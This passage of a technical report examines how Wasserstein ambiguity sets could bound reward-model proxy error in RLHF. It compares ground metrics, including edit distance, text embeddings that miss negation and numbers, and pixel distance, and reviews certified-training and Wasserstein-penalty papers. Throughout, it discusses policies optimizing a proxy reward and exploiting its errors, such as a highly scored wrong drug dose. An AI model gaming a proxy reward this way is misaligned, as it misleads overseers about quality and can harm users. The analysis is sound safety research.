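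Wei and colleagues combine such requirements in two ways. An intersection contains only distributions that satisfy both limits. A Minkowski sum adds a deviation allowed by one limit to a deviation allowed by the other, which gives a larger set. The planner can choose the nominal distribution, the distances and the way of combining them separately, and in many cases the resulting problem still has finite size.

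The framework describes every deviation as a reweighting of the nominal distribution and assumes that this distribution covers the whole outcome space. Wei and colleagues treat the assumption as a technical convenience and also recover known results for discrete data. In their example, the planner blends recorded incidents with prior knowledge, so places with no recorded incidents can still have positive probability.

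The choice of nominal distribution Q is especially important when intersecting a Wasserstein ball with a KL ball. If Q covers only the labelled examples, the intersection excludes E at every radius. If Q instead gives E a probability of one in a million, a KL radius of 1.06 allows E a probability of about 10 percent. A first-order Wasserstein radius of 0.1 allows about 5 percent if E is at a distance of 2 and about 0.5 percent at a distance of 20, so the Wasserstein limit is the stricter one in both cases and sets the limit for the intersection.

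## What makes a distance between outputs meaningful

A Wasserstein ball gives a useful bound on the proxy error only if outputs that are close together have similar proxy errors. The dual formula holds for almost any ground metric, so it can't be used to choose one. The obvious distance often meets the condition for prices or waiting times, but the usual distances for text fail it in cases as simple as a missing "not" or a wrong drug dose.

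### The condition on the ground metric

The proxy error has to be Lipschitz in the ground metric, meaning that its values at any two outputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. With finitely many outputs, every metric satisfies this for some L, so L must also be small enough to be useful. L means little by itself, because the bound depends only on the product of L and the first-order Wasserstein distance between the two policies. Halving all distances doubles L and halves the Wasserstein distance, so the bound stays the same.

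In the next table, only the metric changes, and the nominal distribution and errors are those of the running example. The last two columns describe the policy that produces E a tenth of the time and has a mean error of 0.644.

| Ground metric | L | Worst mean error at radius 0.1 | Policy's distance from Q | Worst mean error at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different outputs at distance 1 | 4.9 | 0.650 | 0.100 | 0.650 |
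| E near (2 from D, 4 from A, B and C) | 2.3 | 0.390 | 0.380 | 0.841 |
| E far (20 from D, 22 from A, B and C) | 0.23 | 0.183 | 2.180 | 0.660 |
| Difference in proxy error | 1 | 0.260 | 0.484 | 0.644 |

If every two different outputs are at distance 1, the first-order Wasserstein ball is the same as the total variation ball, so the bound is again 0.65. L is then the difference between the largest and smallest errors, 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, so it depends on E's error, which has not been tested.

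The metric in the last row would be ideal because its bound equals the policy's actual mean error. But calculating it requires the error of every output, and a developer who knew those errors would not need a ball. A practical metric has to approximate the ideal one with information available before anyone has tested E.

### Edit distance

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It is easy to compute but ignores meaning, so "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" are only one edit apart. Counting edits in whole words has the same problem. Paraphrasing the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" as "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" takes three edits, while negating it by inserting "not" takes one.

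A large change in quality between neighbouring texts doesn't by itself violate the condition. If the reward model lowers its score for the wrong dose by as much as the true reward falls, the proxy error stays the same. The condition fails when the reward model's score doesn't reflect the change. For example, if both doses score 1 but their true rewards are 1 and 0, the proxy errors are 0 and 1, so L is at least 1 per character.

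One such pair is enough to make edit distance no better than total variation. If all proxy errors lie between 0 and 1, the metric that puts all different texts at distance 1 has a constant of at most 1. The edit distance between two different texts is at least 1 and usually much more, so the Wasserstein distance based on it is at least as large as the total variation distance. Multiplying it by a constant of at least 1 gives a bound that is never tighter than the total variation bound and is usually much looser.

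### Embedding distance

Text embedding models convert a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings usually get similar vectors. The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Cosine similarity between embeddings captures paraphrase better than edit distance does, but it is less reliable when texts differ in negation or numbers.

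The polar bear headline comes from *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025). Human annotators scored the headline and its paraphrase at 0.96 for similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of nine embedding models placed the headline closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth placed it equally close to both. On a larger set of sentence pairs, the models placed a sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in about 52 percent of cases when people had scored the pair between 0.6 and 0.8, and in about 23 percent when they had scored it above 0.8.

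This affects a Wasserstein ball that uses one minus the cosine similarity as the cost of moving probability. In one of Cao's models, the headline has a similarity of 0.82 to the paraphrase and 0.94 to the negation, so the costs are 0.18 and 0.06. If Q always produces the original headline, a ball of radius 0.06 around Q contains a policy that always negates it, but no policy that produces the harmless paraphrase more than a third of the time.

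*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether embeddings preserve numbers. Each of its 1,000 items has a question, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", and two answers that differ only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The correct answer should be closer to the question. Across 13 models and 18 number formats, it was closer in 54 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best single result was 74 percent, for one model on numbers such as 0.8, and accuracy on four-digit integers was at chance. In the paper's medical example, a note that records a blood pressure of 120/80 reads almost the same as one that records 180/110, although only the second reading is dangerous.

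The embeddings may contain the missing information even when the distance hardly reflects it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines models that embed images and text in the same space. Adding "not" to a concept moved its embedding by about 31 percent of the vector's length, in a similar direction for different concepts. The paper concludes that the representation encodes negation and that the failure comes from how systems use it.

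Cao's remedy is consistent with this conclusion. It leaves the model unchanged and gives more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations in a set of training examples. This considerably improved the handling of negation, but Cao applies the weights only to tasks where negation matters, because other tasks, such as sorting texts by topic, depend on the information that the weights suppress. Choosing the weights also requires knowing that negation is a problem, and an optimizer may find a difference that nobody has thought of.

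Average accuracy is also the wrong standard for a metric that has to withstand optimization, because the Lipschitz condition must hold for every pair of outputs. A policy that maximizes proxy reward within a limit on embedding distance tends to find the pairs that violate the condition. For example, if a harmful text has a high proxy reward and an embedding close to that of a good answer, the limit does little to stop the policy from producing it.

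Some different texts must share an embedding. A vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can take at most 2^16,384 values, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more texts than that at a length of 1,050 tokens. If two texts with the same vector have different proxy errors, no finite L satisfies the condition. This counting argument doesn't show how easily an optimizer could find such a pair, or whether the two texts would differ in quality.

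### Pixel distance and certified training

Distance between images is commonly measured as the Euclidean distance between their pixel values. Tiny changes in these values rarely matter to people but can make a classifier mislabel an image. The classifier's loss can then rise from nearly zero to a large value over a very short distance, so L is large.

The cause differs from that in the drug-dose example, where a small edit changes the true reward but the reward model's score doesn't reflect the change. In an adversarial image, the correct label stays the same and the classifier's answer changes. A developer can reduce L in this case by training a smoother classifier, but training can't change the effect of a tenfold dose.

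Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, developed such a method for neural networks. It replaces the loss ℓ at a training example z₀ with

$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_z\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\},$$

where c is the cost of changing z₀ to z and γ is a fixed penalty. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Starting from a training example, gradient ascent looks for the changed example with the largest penalized loss.
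2. The network's parameters then move to reduce the loss on the changed example.

The search is reliable when the penalty is strong enough. If c is half the squared distance and the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most K, then for γ above K the penalized loss is strongly concave in z, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent converges to it quickly.

The certificate follows from the Wasserstein dual with λ fixed at γ. For every limit ρ on the average cost,

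$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma].$$

Here W_c is the minimum transport cost over all transport plans. The right-hand side doesn't require knowing which P will occur. Sinha and colleagues extend the guarantee from the training sample to the distribution it was drawn from. Training with their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as with other defences against adversarial images.

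These certificates cover only small changes, because a strong penalty corresponds to a small radius. *MixTrain* (2018), a later paper on verified training, describes the bound as useful only for perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to about 0.1. It also notes that the method requires smooth activation functions, which excludes networks that use ReLUs, a popular activation function with a kink at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

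Their cost function can also forbid some changes. If changing the label has infinite cost, only the image can change, and if changes outside one region of the image have infinite cost, only that region can change. A developer could likewise forbid changes to a drug dose, but the ball would then exclude policies that alter doses, and the bound would not apply to them.

For language models, even the proxy reward's Lipschitz constant is hard to control. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the weights of transformers, the usual architecture for language models, throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21 percent accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4 percent for an unrestricted model. Matching the unrestricted model required raising the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

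That number probably greatly overstates the model's sensitivity, because Newhouse and colleagues calculate it by combining worst-case bounds for the model's components. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unrestricted model. But low sensitivity on a sample doesn't guarantee low sensitivity on the outputs that an optimizer will select. The method worked much better on a small image classifier, where a network with a bound of 15.2 matched the accuracy of an ordinary network with a bound of about 7,600 and was more resistant to adversarial images.

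### A Wasserstein penalty between tokens

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses a Wasserstein distance to limit how far a chatbot's policy moves from its reference. In the motivating example, a model must name the object in a picture of a small cat, choosing from "cat", "kitten", "dog" and "table". The reference policy favours "cat", one trained policy favours "kitten", and another favours "table".

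The KL divergence from the reference is infinite for both trained policies because of support mismatch. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, an f-divergence that is always finite, gives both policies the same value. The Wasserstein distance is smaller for the policy that outputs "kitten" than for the one that outputs "table", because "kitten" is closer in meaning to "cat". In a real model with a full softmax, the KL divergences would be finite, but they would still not depend on what the words mean.

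The method replaces the usual KL penalty with a Wasserstein penalty at each position in the response. It compares the two policies' next-token distributions given the same prompt and preceding tokens. The penalty weights the probability moved from one token to another by the Euclidean distance between the two tokens' embeddings in the reference model.

Solving the exact transport problem at every position would be too slow, so Na and colleagues compute the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term to the transport cost. With cost matrix C and a constant λ, which they set to 100, the optimal plan has the form

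$$\gamma_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-\lambda C_{ij}}\,v_j.$$

The algorithm starts with all u and v equal to 1. It rescales the rows to match one policy's probabilities, then the columns to match the other's, and repeats. The row factors u determine a penalty for each token, which standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can subtract from the reward.

Two shortcuts limit the extra training time per step to 2.5 percent. The program keeps only the 128 most probable tokens of each policy, plus the sampled token, and combines the rest into a single dummy token. It also stores distances only between each token and its 512 nearest neighbours, which in effect sets all other distances to infinity. With exact arithmetic, a next-token distribution that requires moving probability beyond those neighbours would be infinitely far from the reference. The truncated Wasserstein distance therefore excludes some distributions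 at every radius, as the KL divergence does, but because of distance rather than zero probability.

The main experiments used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and holding a helpful dialogue. GPT-4 judged pairs of responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won against the reference policy and against a policy trained with a KL penalty. Na and colleagues call the usual penalty "reverse KL", so the table uses this report's terms instead of their labels. Their α-divergence with α = 0.5 is twice the Hellinger divergence.

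| Penalty | Summaries, against reference | Summaries, against KL | Dialogue, against reference | Dialogue, against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 84.8 | – | 82.8 | – |
| Reverse KL | 31.6 | 4.0 | 80.8 | 56.4 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54.0 | 20.4 | 74.4 | 42.4 |
| Hellinger | 72.4 | 30.4 | 79.2 | 52.4 |
| Total variation | 36.4 | 5.2 | 74.8 | 37.6 |
| Pearson chi-squared | 90.4 | 54.0 | 79.6 | 34.4 |
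| Wasserstein | 92.4 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 61.6 |

The Wasserstein penalty did best in every column. Each figure comes from 250 comparisons and has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the advantage over KL is clear on both tasks. The advantage was smaller in other experiments. The win rate against KL was 56 percent for Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat on dialogue and 53.2 percent for Gemma-7B on summaries, and the second result is consistent with no difference. CodeGemma-7B solved 8.8 percent of programming problems on the first attempt with the Wasserstein penalty and 8.3 percent with KL.

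On summaries, the win rate against KL depended more on the number of rescaling rounds than on the choice of embedding distance. Replacing the Euclidean distance with a cosine distance changed the win rate from 60.8 to 64.4 percent. Cutting the number of rounds from 10 to 5 lowered it to 32.8 percent.

Whether the Wasserstein penalty works because it captures meaning is less clear. Na and colleagues compared it with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are. If the penalty tracks meaning, responses with a lower penalty should be more similar to those of the reference. The correlation was in the expected direction but weak, at 0.22 for summaries and 0.17 for dialogue, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for the KL penalty. The Wasserstein and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.92 with each other during training on summaries.

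A distance between tokens also leaves out much of what matters in a whole answer. Suppose the reference policy writes "Take 5 mg" and the trained policy writes "Take 8 mg" but otherwise behaves the same. The penalty for this change depends on the distance between the two number tokens, which may be small. The rest of the answer adds almost nothing to the penalty, because both policies are compared on the same preceding text, which now includes the wrong dose. A harmless rewording that changes many tokens can have a much larger total penalty.

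Na and colleagues measured response quality and did not derive a bound on the proxy error. Their results support using the Wasserstein penalty to limit an optimizer, but they don't establish the Lipschitz condition that a guarantee would need.

### A Wasserstein ball over rewards

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* avoids the need for a distance between outputs. Its ambiguity set contains distributions over possible rewards, not over responses. For a given prompt, it lists the rewards of all possible responses as a vector and, in the version used for training, measures the distance between two vectors by adding up the absolute differences. Only the mean reward of each response affects a policy's expected value, so the set reduces to every reward vector s with

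$$\sum_i |s_i-R_i|\le\delta,$$

where R is the proxy reward and δ is the radius.

This set allows for errors on unseen outputs without requiring a measure of their distance from the training data. It includes vectors in which E's proxy reward is too high by up to δ. But because it contains no distance between outputs, it cannot represent the idea that similar outputs probably have similar errors.

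The method then minimizes the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the chosen policy's reward and that of the best policy for the same reward vector. Standard DRO instead maximizes the worst-case reward. To compare them, suppose that A to D have a true reward of 0 and E has a true reward of −1. With the proxy errors of the running example, the proxy rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 4, and a radius of 6 is enough to include the true rewards. The paper's formulas then give these policies:

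| Method | Share of E | Share of D | Share of A, B and C together | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0 | −0.967 |
| Worst-case reward | 20% | 20% | 60% | −0.2 |

The regret method does worse here because it relies more on the proxy's ranking of the responses. The paper proves that the method gets at least as much true reward as standard DRO if this ranking is correct. In the example, the proxy ranks the worst response first, which is the kind of mistake an optimizer exploits.

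In the paper's experiment, the proxy's ranking was mostly right, agreeing with a separate "gold" reward model on 85.7 percent of pairs. The gold reward of a policy based on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct peaked at 1.43 above the initial policy's with the regret method, 1.27 with the same kind of training but no robust correction, and 0.79 with standard DRO. These results show that standard DRO can be too cautious when the proxy is fairly accurate, but they don't show how the regret method performs when the highest-ranked response is badly overrated.

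### Learning the distance from the same data

A developer who lacks a good metric might use the labelled examples to learn one, or to estimate L for an existing metric. One objection is that this is circular, because the metric has to be right about unseen outputs and the labelled examples contain none.

The running example shows how the estimate can fail. The four tested responses are all at distance 2 from one another, and their errors differ by at most 0.3, so the largest observed ratio of error difference to distance is 0.15. When E is near, the true constant is 2.3. The policy that produces E a tenth of the time is at distance 0.38 from Q, so the estimated constant gives a bound of 0.16 + 0.15 × 0.38 = 0.217, but the policy's actual mean error is 0.644.

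This bound is as misleading as a KL ball's because both calculations use only the errors of responses that people compared. Testing more pairs from the same source can raise the estimate of L, but the largest ratio in any sample is only a lower limit on the true constant. An embedding model trained on other texts was trained on a wider range of outputs, but that isn't evidence that its distances match the errors of a particular reward model.

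The proxy error depends on both the proxy reward and the true reward, and the circularity objection mainly concerns how quickly the true reward changes with distance. A developer can calculate the proxy reward of any text without human labels, and can therefore search for nearby texts with very different proxy rewards. Finding the true reward of an unseen text requires a new judgement.

### Knowledge from outside the training data

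Domain knowledge can determine which distance to use when the loss is a known function of the outcome. Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, considers a state deciding who should join an employment programme, using data from a trial in another state. The outcome is a person's earnings, and the aim is to maximize average earnings. The natural metric is distance in dollars, and the loss is negative earnings, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. If the distribution of earnings in every group of similar people shifts by at most 500 dollars, average earnings under any fixed rule fall by at most 500 dollars.

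Kido's ambiguity set allows levels of earnings that never occurred in the trial, but it requires personal characteristics such as age and previous earnings to stay within the range the trial covered. When Kido applied the method to data from welfare-to-work programmes of the early 1980s, the robust rule gave better results in the target population than a naive rule. The naive rule allowed the two populations to differ in personal characteristics but assumed that people with the same characteristics had the same distribution of outcomes in both.

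Similar knowledge exists for parts of a text. A pharmacist could specify how much a given change in dose matters, and a program could extract the doses and compare them. But nobody can list in advance every feature that affects the quality of a summary or a piece of advice.

Human judgements of similarity could fill some of this gap, depending on what annotators are asked. On the scale behind Cao's data, 0 means that two texts are on different topics and 0.6 means that they are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. Cao notes that this scale mainly reflects topic and leaves out negation. Asking whether two answers would serve a user equally well is closer to the purpose, but this amounts to asking how much their true rewards differ, and people can answer only for the pairs they see.

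A developer who is unsure which metric is right can use the largest of several candidate distances for each pair of outputs. If the candidates are scaled so that the proxy error should have a Lipschitz constant of at most L under each, the resulting bound is valid as long as at least one candidate satisfies that condition. For example, if an embedding puts "Take 5 mg" next to "Take 50 mg" but a comparison of doses puts them far apart, the combined distance is large. This loosens the bound, because every Wasserstein distance grows or stays the same. If every candidate misses the same difference, the bound is still wrong.

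The safest choice sets the distance between any two different outputs to the largest possible difference in error. This requires no judgement about similarity, and the resulting distance between distributions is total variation, up to a constant factor.

### How far a policy can move before the bound is useless

Even with a correct metric, the bound is useful only if L times the distance is small compared with the variation in rewards. Suppose the proxy error has a Lipschitz constant L of 0.5 and optimization has moved the policy a first-order distance of 5 from Q. The bound then exceeds the mean error under Q by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If rewards vary by only about 1, a developer already knows that the error cannot rise this much. For the bound to add no more than 0.1, the policy would have to stay within a distance of 0.2 of Q, or L would have to be at most 0.02 at the current distance.

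A ball has to be large enough to contain the optimized policy, but a larger ball gives a weaker bound. A developer can reduce this tradeoff by using the known range of the errors. If the errors on two outputs never differ by more than M, their difference is at most the smaller of L × d and M, and the transport plan can use this limit as its cost.

The gain is largest when a few outputs move a long way. If a tenth of the probability moves a distance of 50 and the rest doesn't move, the average distance is 5 and the ordinary bound adds 2.5. With M = 1, the capped cost adds only 0.1. But if all the probability moves a distance of 5, the capped cost adds 1, which is again the whole range.

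The choice of Q also affects the distance. If Q is the set of labelled examples and the reference policy is already at a distance of 4 from it, the bound with L = 0.5 adds 2 before optimization begins. Measuring distance from the reference policy instead removes that 2. The developer can estimate the reference policy's mean proxy error from fresh labelled samples, then add L times the distance that optimization has moved the policy. The bound no longer depends on how many texts are new, but it still requires an L that holds for responses nobody has judged.
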